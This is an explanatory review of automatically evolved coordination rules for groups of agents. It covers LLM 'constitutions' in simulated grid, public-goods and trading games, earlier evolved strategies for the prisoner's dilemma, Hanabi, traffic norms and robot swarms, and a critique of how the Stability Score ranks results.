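# Automatically evolved rules for coordinating multiple AI agents, and how interpretable they are

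## What are evolved coordination rules?

Evolved coordination rules are instructions for a group of agents, found by an automatic search through trial and selection rather than written by a person. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The search proposes sets of rules, runs a simulated game in which the agents follow each set, records how well the group did, and bases its next proposals on the sets that scored best. Researchers were already evolving rule lists for card-playing programs in the 2010s. In 2026 they applied the idea to short written rulebooks for groups of language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

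In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) built a small simulated world where six language-model agents gather wood, stone and gems for two building projects. Each agent can do one thing per turn, so an agent holding wood for its team's shelter must choose between delivering it and telling the others where it came from. Under a rulebook that asked agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, one agent took the honesty rule as a reason to share information and sent a message instead of delivering the wood. An agent in the same position delivered the wood when the top rule was to deposit needed materials at once.

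It is hard to know in advance whether an agent should send a message or carry materials. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it on a grid of 36, so a message might save a teammate several turns of searching. But if every agent reports and none carries, the shelter does not get built. A person writing the rule by hand has to guess how these effects balance, while a search can run the game both ways and compare the scores.

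### Games, partial views and free-riding

The formal name for such a setting is a Markov game. At each step, the game is in some state and every agent picks an action. The actions together determine the next state and each agent's reward. An agent's policy maps what it observes to what it does. When agents see only part of the state, as on the grid, the game is partially observable, and rules have to work for agents that have different information.

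Some games add a conflict of interest. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give the usual test for two players. Mutual cooperation must yield a higher payoff than mutual defection, than being exploited, and than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one) or fear (defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating with one). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives: two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0.

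With more players, the typical selfish act is free-riding, or taking a share of what the others contribute without contributing anything. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) uses a public goods game in which six players each receive 10 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally among all six. If everyone puts in all their tokens, each ends the round with 15. If one player keeps its tokens while the other five put in all of theirs, the free-rider ends with 22.5 and the others with 12.5.

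A player earns more by withholding, whatever the others do. Suppose *k* of the other five players contribute fully and the rest contribute nothing. Contributing fully then earns 2.5 × (*k* + 1) tokens, and withholding earns 10 + 2.5 × *k*, which is always 7.5 more. But if all six players withhold, each gets 10 tokens instead of the 15 they would each get if everyone contributed fully.

In a public goods game, cooperation is a visible act, but in a grid world no single move counts as cooperating. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as a property of whole policies. They sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones, measure what each kind earns against the other over the long run, and call the game a sequential social dilemma if those earnings pass the two-player test. Rule writers face the same difficulty, because a rule such as "cooperate" leaves open which of an agent's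 hundreds of small moves would count. Coordination can also fail without selfishness. Teammates who all want the shelter finished can still waste their turns, and much of a good rulebook is about making their work fit together.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in training

A language-model agent receives its rules as text. On every turn, the program that runs the game sends the model a prompt that describes the game and gives the agent's current observations, and the model replies with an action. The grid-game template published by Niranjani and colleagues sets out the agent's objectives, explains how to gather and deposit, lists the permitted actions, and ends with a heading for behavioural guidelines. Under that heading the program pastes the constitution, a short, prioritised list of rules that every agent in the group receives. If the program leaves that section empty, the same model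 plays without a constitution but still gets some advice, because the template itself urges agents to put gathering and depositing ahead of communication.

This procedure doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can swap one rulebook for another and run the game again within minutes, which makes searching over rulebooks practical. But a rule can affect the game only by influencing the model that reads it. For example, each rule has a priority number, and agents are supposed to obey the higher-ranked rule when two conflict, but nothing in the game enforces the ranking.

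The word "constitution" comes from a training method that does change the model's weights. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful answers. They had a model answer provocative requests, criticise each answer against a written principle drawn at random from a list, and revise it. They then trained the model on the revisions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and those comparisons became the reward for further training. The trained model behaves differently even when the principles are not in its prompt. Anthropic, where they worked, still uses a written constitution this way. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training.

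Constitutional AI also differs in that people wrote its rules, which govern how a single assistant treats its users. Bai and colleagues used about ten principles, which they say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes. A more systematic method, such as evolutionary search, might choose better ones.

### One cycle of the search

Suppose the shelter team's current rulebook contains only a request to help one's teammates. The search runs the game with that rulebook in every prompt and computes a score from the result. This score is the rulebook's fitness, which the search uses to rank candidates. It then selects a parent from the rulebooks scored so far, usually a good one, and makes a copy with a change, called a mutation. The mutation might add a line saying that an agent carrying wood must deliver it before sending any message. The search plays the game with the altered rulebook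 and stores it with its own score. Later rounds will tend to build on the new line if it helped, without anyone needing to know why, and the line will probably disappear if it hurt.

Evolution depends on mutations that are sometimes improvements. Classical evolutionary methods mutate candidates at random, which works tolerably when a candidate is a list of numbers, because a small change usually has a small effect. But random edits usually break a program or turn an English sentence into nonsense. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared random mutation with a language model on a tiny program that adds four bits and reports whether the sum is odd. They introduced up to five bugs and tested whether a single mutation could fix them all. Random mutation did exponentially worse with each added bug, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts. A fairly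 small language model trained on human programmers' edits could fix all five at once, because it had learned which changes belong together. They worked with Python code but noted that one could also evolve text in natural language.

The modern form of the method comes from mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator. The system puts two of its better programs into a prompt, in order of score, and asks the model to write the next in the series. The evaluator runs the new program, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score. The model's weights did not change during the search. After about a million samples, FunSearch had found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line (in the arithmetic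 modulo 3 that the problem uses), larger than any previously known. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a successor that evolves whole codebases rather than single functions. By the time of Google DeepMind's 2026 update, also titled *AlphaEvolve*, the company was regularly using the system to help design its AI chips.

Outside researchers mostly use a free, open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. Its announcement, *OpenEvolve* (2025), describes one search in detail. The task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The starting program arranged the circles in rings and scored about 1.87. The search had found a hexagonal pattern scoring 2.18 by generation 10 and a grid scoring 2.32 by generation 100. The final program dropped fixed patterns and called a standard numerical optimiser, which scored 2.634, against AlphaEvolve's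 2.635. "Discovered by evolution" is often an imprecise description. In this case, the developer ran the search in two phases and rewrote the prompt for the second to suggest optimisation techniques, which probably contributed to the final improvement.

Kumar and colleagues and Niranjani and colleagues both evolved their constitutions with the software OpenEvolve. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) also uses it, to evolve rival rulebooks for two factions. Moving from mathematics to societies of agents makes evaluation less certain. A computer can check conclusively whether three points lie in a line, but a group of agents' score depends on the formula the researchers chose. The same rulebook can also earn different scores from one run to the next, because language models sample their replies.

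### Three forms of rule

The oldest form is a list or tree of fixed conditions. In *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2018) evolved players for Hanabi, a cooperative card game with hidden information. They searched for the best order for a fixed set of rules. The player goes down the list and acts on the first rule that applies. In a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests leads to an action instead. *BASIL* (2025), a paper on evolving compact symbolic rules, traces one line of work on such trees to Custode and Iacca. The conditions in both forms are unambiguous, but the search cannot use ideas that nobody supplied. When Canaan and colleagues wanted more expressive rules, they had to add them.

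A natural-language constitution removes that limit, since a mutation can add anything that can be stated in a sentence. It also requires an executor, in this case a language model, to turn the written rules into actions. One rule that Niranjani and colleagues publish requires an agent carrying needed materials to deposit them immediately, and includes the instruction "Do NOT move or gather on that turn." But an agent in their game must be at the building site to deposit, so an agent three squares away that followed the rule literally would never deliver its wood. A language model can infer from the rest of the prompt that it should walk there first, and presumably does.

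Program code has no such latitude. Written as a code policy, a program that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes, the wood rule might look like this:

```python
def choose_action(state, me):
    if carries_needed_material(state, me):
        if at_building_site(state, me):
            return DEPOSIT
        return step_towards_site(state, me)
    return gather_or_search(state, me)
```

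The walk to the site is now explicit, as is the absence of messages from this agent. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write Python policies of this kind for two games. One is Cleanup, in which apples grow only while some agent cleans a river, to its own disadvantage, so the others can free-ride. All ten agents run the same program, and the language model that wrote it takes no part in play. This work differs from the constitution studies in two ways. Gallego's programs can read the entire state of the game, whereas a grid agent sees nine squares. The method also refines one program three times in a row instead of keeping a population of competitors, so it is better described as a close relative of evolutionary search than as an instance of it.

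The forms can also be combined. *ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) mutates a policy as a plain-language description, which people can read, and then compiles the description into a program, which a machine can execute without further interpretation.

One open question is whether evolved rules work better than rules people write, as Kumar and colleagues report of theirs, and whether they still do so outside the game in which they evolved. Another is whether reading the rules is enough to predict what the agents will do. Researchers who evolve rules or programs regularly cite legibility as an advantage over neural networks, whose weights nobody can read, and it has sometimes clearly helped. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that one evolved program treated its inputs symmetrically, confirmed the symmetry, and used it to improve their results well beyond what the program itself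 had found. But they were reading code, which runs as written, whereas a constitution shows only what the agents were told to do.

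## Did evolved rules beat hand-written ones before language models?

Evolved rules had beaten hand-written ones several times before researchers used language models in the search. Most of those wins came in the game in which the rules had evolved, often against the same opponents. The margins were often small, and the search usually built its rules from parts that people had supplied.

### The prisoner's dilemma

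In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of this game between programs that people submitted. The first had 14 entries and the second had 62, whose entrants had seen the results of the first. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out that the final program that ran the second tournament no longer exists, though the strategies do.

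Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether a genetic algorithm could match tit-for-tat from a random start. A genetic algorithm mutates candidates at random and combines parts of two good ones. Axelrod considered strategies that look back three rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and a strategy lists a C (cooperate) or a D (defect) for each. Six more letters encode the player's assumptions about the three rounds before the game began, which determine its opening moves. Each strategy is therefore a string of 70 letters, and there are about 10²¹ possible strings.

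Each run evolved a population of 20 strings for 50 generations. A string's fitness was its weighted average score against eight entries from the second tournament, whose results accounted for 98% of the variation in that tournament's scores. In most of the 40 runs, the evolved rules closely resembled tit-for-tat, making the same choice 95% of the time. But in 11 runs, the median member of the population scored at least 450 points per game, compared with 428 for tit-for-tat. Two players who cooperated throughout a 151-move game would get 453 each, so these rules earned almost as much as constant mutual cooperation would have, even though some of their opponents were difficult.

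The evolved rules that beat hand-written ones did so by breaking what had seemed the main lesson of the tournaments, never to defect first. They defected on the opening move, used the reply to identify the opponent, and then exploited one of the eight opponents while settling into cooperation with most of the others. No human entrant had managed this. However, the human entrants wrote their rules for opponents they had not seen, while each run of the algorithm played 1,000 games against each of the same eight. Axelrod declined to call the new rules better than tit-for-tat because they were probably not very robust in other environments.

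Axelrod could read the strings letter by letter. Most populations, for example, had evolved to keep cooperating after three rounds of mutual cooperation and to defect after an unprovoked defection. But some letters were meaningless. They covered histories that almost never occurred, and had spread only because a successful ancestor happened to carry them. Axelrod couldn't have identified these letters from a single string, but he had repeated the search and could see which letters differed between runs.

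Thirty years later, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, entered trained strategies in a much larger field. Despite the title, they trained most of these strategies with an evolutionary algorithm. They ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the top 11 places, and tit-for-tat never won. The best strategy was a lookup table that chooses a move from the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. It averaged 2.955 points per turn, about 3% more than the best human-designed strategy, DBS, which builds a model of its opponent and averaged 2.857.

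The trained strategies had an advantage similar to the one in Axelrod's experiment, because they had practised against many of the players they then met. They did less well in a second tournament, where each move had a 5% chance of flipping to its opposite. DBS, which its designers had built to cope with such errors, won 75% of the time, and the evolved lookup table fell out of the top 15. When strategies were ranked by matches won instead of points, one that always defects came near the top, and none of the 15 highest point scorers made the top 15. *Top Score in Axelrod Tournament* (2021) lists a newer strategy, prof352, just ahead of the evolved lookup table.

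In the tournament without errors, choosing a readable form did not hurt performance, since the lookup table finished ahead of the neural networks. But Harper and colleagues still relied mostly on plots of how often their winners cooperated with each opponent to understand how those winners behaved. The plots show that the top strategies never defect first and soon retaliate against players who do, which is hard to see from a table of 64 entries.

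### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players share one score, with a maximum of 25. Each player sees every hand except their own, and players use a limited number of hints to tell each other about the colours and numbers of their cards. Canaan and colleagues began with 50 hand-written rules, such as one for playing a card that is probably safe. They evolved a population of 200 orderings of these rules over 500 generations, with separate lists for playing with copies of the same agent and for playing with seven other programs, some of them deliberately bad.

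Their published averages separate what the search contributed from what people added along the way:

| Rule list | With copies of itself | With other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier hand-written list | 18.16 | 11.18 |
| Evolved order of existing rules | 18.38 | 11.45 |
| Evolved order, with new hand-written rules | 19.07 | 11.50 |
| Separate evolved lists for two players and for three or more | 19.32 | 11.65 |

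Reordering the existing rules produced 0.22 of the 1.16 points gained in play with copies, or about a fifth. The largest gain came after Canaan and colleagues wrote new rules, including one that treats a hint as a suggestion to play the card. The 0.27-point gain in play with other programs is slightly too high because it is measured from a low starting score. The best hand-written list scored 11.28 when they ran it themselves, so the evolved order beat it by 0.17 points.

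Some human-designed players were much stronger than anything in the table. One group of programs, which use a shared code to pack an instruction for every teammate into a single hint, scored 24.68 in five-player games. Canaan and colleagues left these out of the comparison because they fail with partners who don't know the code. They also left out a program that searched ahead through possible moves. It scored 20.22 but took about ten seconds per move, and the competition allowed only 40 milliseconds. A faster program of this kind later won the competition in 2018 and 2019, according to *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020).

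The evolved lists are short enough to read, but a rule's effect can depend on the rules before it. One list has nine rules. The first plays a card that is more than 80% likely to be playable, if the group has more than one life left. The second is the same with a 60% threshold, which makes the first redundant. The third gives a hint about a useful card, and the fourth plays a card that is certain to be safe. Because the second rule already covers certain cards while more than one life remains, the fourth matters only on the last life, when the player prefers giving a useful hint to making a safe play.

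Canaan and colleagues also compared the best rule lists from different runs. In games with three or more players, 19 of 20 lists put playing a card before giving a hint, compared with 12 of 20 in two-player games. They suspect that a lone partner more often needs a warning before discarding something valuable, though they don't claim that this analysis is statistically rigorous.

### Right of way at a junction

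A Hanabi program always follows its list of rules, but people and many artificial agents can ignore a rule that doesn't suit them. Researchers on multi-agent systems call a rule a "norm" if it restricts what an agent should do in some situation but leaves the agent able to disobey. Norm synthesis is the automatic design of norms. Morales and López-Sánchez describe one approach, in which a central authority watches the agents for undesired states and writes simple norms to prevent those states.

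In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017), Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues wanted norms that agents would also have a reason to keep, so they borrowed a test from evolutionary game theory. A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once most agents follow it, an agent that switches to another norm does worse. The test uses *ρ*(*a*, *b*), the average payoff to an agent following norm *a* when it meets one following norm *b*. Norm *n* is stable if, for every alternative *m*, either *ρ*(*n*, *n*) > *ρ*(*m*, *n*), or the two are equal and *ρ*(*n*, *m*) > *ρ*(*m*, *m*).

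Their example is a junction where one car arrives from the left and another from the right. If both go, they collide and get 0. A car that goes while the other stops gets 1, and a car that stops gets 0.7. There are four possible norms: neither car has to stop, the left car gives way, the right car gives way, or both do. If a car is equally likely to arrive from either side, these are its average payoffs:

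| Norm the car follows | Other car: no rule | Other car: left gives way | Other car: right gives way | Other car: both give way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Left gives way | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Right gives way | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Both give way | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If all other drivers follow the norm that the left car gives way, a driver earns 0.85 by following it too and less by doing anything else, so the norm is stable. The norm that the right car gives way is stable for the same reason. Always stopping is not stable, because a car that never stopped would earn 1 among drivers who always did. Having no rule is not stable either, because a car that always stopped would earn 0.7 while the rest collided.

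The method of Morales and colleagues gives each norm to a quarter of the cars and lets successful norms spread. A norm's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. In the first round, always stopping has the highest payoff, 0.7 against an average of 0.6, and its share rises from 25% to 27.5%. This advantage doesn't last, because each additional car that stops raises the payoff for going. Of the two one-sided norms, the more common one has the higher payoff, so a small early lead tends to grow until nearly every car follows the same norm. Which of the two wins is a matter of chance, so there is no deeper reason to find in the final rule.

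A person could write this right-of-way rule in a minute, and the system's version is just as easy to read as a hand-written one. The system's advantage is that nobody has to specify where conflicts arise. It monitors the cars, treats each new kind of conflict as a game, and estimates the payoffs from what happens. In simulated traffic, it found sets of norms that avoided collisions. Its test is also stricter than a group score. A search that gives every agent the same rulebook and measures the group's performance, as in the 2026 constitution studies, doesn't check whether one agent would gain by ignoring the rules.

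A stable norm may still not serve the purpose people had in mind. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) search for the norms whose outcomes most promote a stated value. An earlier paper of theirs, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, applies the idea to norms with adjustable settings, which might include the size of a fine. The result depends on stating the value completely. If the only value at the junction is avoiding collisions, making both cars stop is as good as either one-sided rule, even though no car ever gets through.

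Montes and Sierra also measure each norm's contribution using the Shapley value, which is the average change a norm makes when it joins the others, taken over every order in which they could be added. Suppose "the left car stops" and "the right car stops" are separate norms. If the goal is to avoid collisions, the first norm added contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of one half. If the goal is to get one car through without a crash, the first norm adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so each averages zero. Either norm is useful alone, but together they stop both cars, which someone reading them one at a time could miss.

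Later work considers several values at once. Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) use multi-objective evolutionary algorithms to find norms for agents with different values. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) warns that a regulation's norms may not promote the values it was meant to serve. An agent can meet a norm's condition in full, whereas it promotes a value to a greater or lesser degree.

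### Robot swarms

Designing rules for a robot swarm is hard because the goal is for the group as a whole, while the program runs on each robot separately. In *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, Jones, Studley and colleagues (2018) evolved controllers for 25 small robots that had to carry imaginary food back to a nest. Each controller was a behaviour tree, a nested set of tests and actions that the robot ran through twice a second. The study did not compare these with hand-written controllers, because its aim was to produce a controller that people could understand.

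The search kept the best tree from 25 independent runs. A table of the top trees lists its fitness as 0.104, apparently the score used to select it. It averaged 0.075 in 200 further simulations and 0.058 on real robots. Some of the drop in simulation is expected, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually due partly to luck. The further drop on real robots reflects the difference between the simulator and the real world.

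Jones and colleagues simplified the winning tree by hand and could then explain most of it. A robot drives forward until it reaches food, alternates between turning left and moving forward until it is out of the food area, then drives forward again, which will probably take it back to the nest. The evolved tree also contained a good deal of clutter, such as a test that could succeed only if the robot moved 59 millimetres in half a second, when these robots cover about four in that time. They write that they still could not predict the swarm's behaviour from the tree, because that behaviour depends on how the robots interact.

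Their later work gives better evidence that readability is useful. In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, Jones, Winfield and colleagues (2019) had robots evolve their own controllers in under 15 minutes, analysed one of the controllers, and used what they learned to improve it significantly by hand.

Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015), in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, ran a much more careful comparison with human designers. Five doctoral students with about two years' experience in swarm robotics each invented a task for 20 robots, such as gathering in a shelter or spreading out into a connected network. They didn't know which design methods the study would compare. Each student then designed controllers for two of the other students' tasks. For one, they could write any program they liked. For the other, they had to combine 12 ready-made modules into a state machine,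 a diagram of at most four behaviours with conditions for switching between them.

The main automatic method, Vanilla, searched the same space of state machines. Another method, EvoStick, evolved a neural network. The students and the automatic methods used the same simulator and measure of success. The students had four hours per task and could watch the simulated robots move. Each automatic method had 200,000 simulation runs, which took a 400-core cluster a little over two hours. Francesca and colleagues then tested every design ten times on real robots.

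The students did best overall when they had to use the modules. Vanilla came next, significantly ahead of both EvoStick and the students' unrestricted programs. The students had expected to do better without the restriction. Francesca and colleagues suggest that a restricted design is less able to fit the quirks of a simulator, so its performance drops less when it moves to real robots.

This result makes it hard to speak of a single human baseline. Vanilla beat the human experts when they could write unrestricted programs, but lost when the same experts were given its building blocks. This means that much of Vanilla's advantage came from its modules, which people had designed. The Hanabi scores support this, since the biggest improvement there followed new hand-written rules. A fair test of a search therefore gives human designers the same parts and lets them test and revise their designs,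 which Axelrod's entrants could never do against the final field.

Francesca and colleagues then replaced Vanilla's search procedure with a better one, which repeatedly samples new designs close to the survivors of the previous round. The new method, Chocolate, beat the students' modular designs overall, with a clear lead on two of the five tasks and a small lead or none on the others. Chocolate's designers already knew how Vanilla had done on these tasks, although they changed only the search procedure and ran it with its default settings. Only one student used each manual method on each task, and all five students came from the same laboratory and co-authored the paper. Francesca and colleagues accept that the result doesn't generalise to swarm experts as a whole. They didn't test whether people could read the winning designs, though a diagram with four states should be manageable.

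Few studies have followed their example. A year later, Francesca and Birattari (2016), in *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, found that papers proposing new methods typically did not compare them even with existing automatic ones. *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees* does compare Chocolate's state machines with behaviour trees that another method builds from ready-made modules. In many settings, the trees did no better. Other researchers have continued to evolve trees for the sake of readability. In *Evolving Behaviour Trees for Supervisory Control of Robot Swarms*, for example, Hogg, Harvey and colleagues evolve strategies for a human supervisor guiding the swarm.

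## Which games are used, and how is success scored?

Most results on evolved rules for language-model agents come from five small games. Kumar and colleagues use a grid-world, and Niranjani and colleagues use a longer version of it along with a public goods game and a trading game. Both studies rank constitutions by a single number, the Stability Score. Gallego evaluates programs in two older games, Gathering and Cleanup, and measures different aspects of the outcome separately.

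### The grid-world

The first grid-world has 36 squares, six agents and 40 turns. Three agents form the Shelter team, which needs 150 wood. The other three form the Market team, which needs 120 stone and 30 gems. Each agent gets one action per turn. It can move one square, gather one unit, deposit, give a resource away, send a message, rest, attack or steal. An attack succeeds 25% of the time and removes the victim from the game. A theft succeeds 40% of the time and takes one resource.

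After turns 10, 20, 30 and 40, a rule called the Overseer removes the agent that has deposited the least. Removal depends only on rank, so an agent can protect itself by depositing more or by making a rival deposit less. The Overseer removes an agent each time however well the group is doing, so at most two of the six agents remain at the end. Kumar and colleagues call a society successful if it completes both projects and each team still has a member, but their score doesn't depend on which teams the survivors belong to.

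The published rules of this game can't all be right. With one agent removed every ten turns, the agents have 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 turns in total. At one unit per turn, they could gather at most 180 of the 300 units that the projects need, even if walking and depositing took no time. That is 60% of the work, or 75% under a formula that gave the gems half of the Market's weight. Yet Kumar and colleagues report an average completion of 91% for their best constitution, so the simulation presumably used smaller targets or larger loads. The carrying limit is also unclear. According to the appendix, agents can carry any amount, but the model that wrote one of the comparison constitutions was told that they carry one resource at a time.

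Niranjani and colleagues keep the grid, the teams and the odds of attack and theft, but they extend the game from 40 to 80 turns and let an agent send a message and take a physical action in the same turn. A rule against unnecessary messages saves time directly in the 40-turn game, where every message uses up a turn of work, but in the 80-turn game it can help only less directly, for instance by keeping agents from distracting each other.

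The second game is also less than twice as long in practice. If the Overseer removes one agent every ten turns, it removes the last one at turn 60, and the group gets 210 agent-turns in total, only 30 more than in the first game. The paper mentions four removals, which would leave two survivors, but its appendix reports that no agent survived any grid-world run.

### Public goods and trading

The follow-up uses a public goods game that lasts 40 rounds. In each round, six players each divide 10 tokens between themselves and a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by *m*, normally 1.5, and split equally among the players still in the game. With *m* at 1.5, if one player contributes nothing and the other five contribute everything, the free-rider ends the first round with 22.5 tokens and the others with 12.5 each.

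A player who contributes one token gets *m*/*n* back, where *n* is the number of players left. At *m* = 1.5, the return is a quarter of a token with six players and half a token with three, so withholding still earns a player more after the group has shrunk. Contributing increases the group's total only when *m* is above 1, regardless of its size. At *m* = 1 the pool only redistributes tokens, and at *m* = 0.75, which Niranjani and colleagues also test, the group loses a quarter of every token contributed.

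Players can respond to free-riders through costly punishment, in which a player spends one to three tokens and each token spent removes three from the target. If all five contributors in the example spend one token each on the free-rider, it ends the round with 7.5 and they end with 11.5. Free-riding is then no longer worthwhile, but the group has lost 20 tokens. If only one contributor spends a token, the free-rider still has 19.5.

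The Overseer undermines cooperation in this game because it removes the player with the least wealth. In the grid-world it removes the agent that has contributed the least, which gives everyone a reason to work. After ten rounds of this game with one unpunished free-rider, the free-rider has 225 tokens and everyone else has 125, so the Overseer removes a contributor.

In the trading game, six traders have 40 turns to exchange grain, ore, timber, cloth and spice. Each starts with a private stock, typically 5 to 15 units of about three goods, and has a private goal of 6 to 12 units of two goods. A trader can propose, accept or reject a trade, or do nothing, and can also send a message. Traders can't produce goods, so they have to work out who needs what from offers and messages. The Overseer removes the trader furthest from completing its goal.

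### The Stability Score

The Stability Score *S* combines productivity *P*, survival *V* and conflict *C*, each between 0 and 1:

*S* = max(0, 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*)

Survival is always the share of the six agents still in the game at the end. The other two terms have a different meaning in each game:

| Game | Productivity | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-world | Average completion of the two projects | Attacks and thefts divided by 10, up to 1 |
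| Public goods | Average wealth divided by a reference level, up to 1 | Punishment tokens divided by the total token budget |
| Trading | Average share of each trader's goal completed | Deceptive proposals and rejections divided by all proposals |

These definitions matter because the search optimises whatever they reward. In the grid-world, each attack or theft lowers the score by 0.02, as much as losing four percentage points of productivity would, but there is no further penalty after the tenth. In the trading game, turning down a bad offer and offering goods one doesn't have both count as conflict. In the public goods game, punishing a free-rider counts as conflict, but free-riding does not. Niranjani and colleagues write in their main text that conflict in this game means free-riding within a team, but the instructions they gave to the search use the definition in the table.

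The appendix lists zero conflict for every public goods and trading run, but this is inconsistent with the scores it reports. In the first trading run without a constitution, productivity was 0.727 and a third of the traders survived. With no conflict, the score would be 0.464, but the reported score is 0.409, which implies a conflict level of about 0.27.

In the first public goods run at *m* = 1 without a constitution, the agents seem to have punished one another, even though the table lists conflict as zero. Contributions can't change the group's total wealth at that setting, so only punishment should reduce it. The six players together ended about 257 tokens short of what they would have had without punishment. Each punishment token destroys four tokens of wealth, one from the punisher and three from the target, so the players apparently spent about 64 tokens on punishment. Dividing that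 by a budget of 2,400 tokens (six players, 40 rounds, 10 tokens each) gives a conflict level of 0.027 and a score of 0.416, which exactly matches the printed score.

### How high can the score go?

In the 40-turn grid-world, the best possible outcome is full productivity, two survivors out of six and no conflict, which scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/6 = 0.6. In the 80-turn version nobody survives, so the survival term is zero and the maximum is 0.5. One run reached that score, with full productivity and no conflict. Niranjani and colleagues give a maximum of about 0.6 for all their games, which makes the 80-turn results look further from perfect than they are.

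The public goods game has a lower maximum score for a different reason. Productivity is measured against the wealth of a player who stays for all 40 rounds while everyone contributes fully, which is 15 × 40 = 600 tokens at *m* = 1.5. But players stop earning when the Overseer removes them, so under full contribution the six players end with 150, 300, 450, 600, 600 and 600 tokens, an average of 450. Productivity is therefore 0.75 and the score is 0.475, which is the highest possible.

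| Game | Highest productivity | Share surviving | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-world, 40 turns | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| Grid-world, 80 turns | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Public goods, *m* = 1.5 or 1 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, *m* = 0.75 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| Trading | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 |

Another problem is that at *m* = 0.75 the reference level is still the wealth from full contribution, although contributing now makes everyone poorer. Full contribution yields 7.5 tokens per round, while players who keep all their tokens earn 10. Full contribution scores 0.475 at every multiplier, even though players end up half as rich at 0.75 as at 1.5. Players therefore get poorer as *m* falls, even under a constitution whose score stays level.

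### Do the weights matter?

Kumar and colleagues justify their weights with theories of social welfare. Productivity gets the most weight because it measures the group's total output. The weight on survival is meant to protect the worst-off, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. The weight on conflict reflects the harm agents do to each other. They acknowledge that any such formula rests on value judgements.

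The survival term does little of what it was meant to do, because the Overseer removes the worst-off agent on schedule under every constitution. Unless agents kill each other, every group in the 40-turn game gets the same 0.1 for survival, so only productivity and conflict affect the ranking. Kumar and colleagues also reject a simple count of deposited resources, partly because it would not penalise a group in which one agent does all the work. Their own score has the same weakness, because productivity depends on how complete the projects are, regardless of who completed them.

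A test of whether the weights drive the results varied each one by 0.1 in either direction, across 27 combinations. The evolved constitution always came first, followed by the helpful, harmless and honest (HHH) baseline and then an adversarial constitution with instructions to sabotage and hoard. These changes could hardly have affected the ranking, because the evolved constitution had higher productivity than the HHH baseline and equal survival and conflict, so it wins whenever productivity has a positive weight. The HHH baseline likewise beat the adversarial constitution on all three terms.

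Only the constitution that a language model wrote in one attempt involves a trade-off between productivity and conflict. It was more productive than the HHH baseline but had some conflict, so their ranking would reverse if conflict weighed more than about 2.3 times as much as productivity. None of the tested weightings comes near that ratio. Repeating the search with different weights would be a more useful test, because the weights help decide which rules survive each round. A search that penalised conflict less might have kept a rule that allowed some theft.

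The lower limit of zero also hides information. Without it, the adversarial constitution would have scored about −0.07. Kumar and colleagues describe its score of zero as societal collapse. All its agents did die, but the group completed 26% of its projects before they died, compared with 30% under the HHH baseline.

### Gathering and Cleanup

In Gathering, agents collect apples worth one point each and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove an agent for a while. Hitting someone earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to leave more apples for oneself. Leibo and colleagues introduced the game with two players and found that learning agents became more aggressive when apples were scarce.

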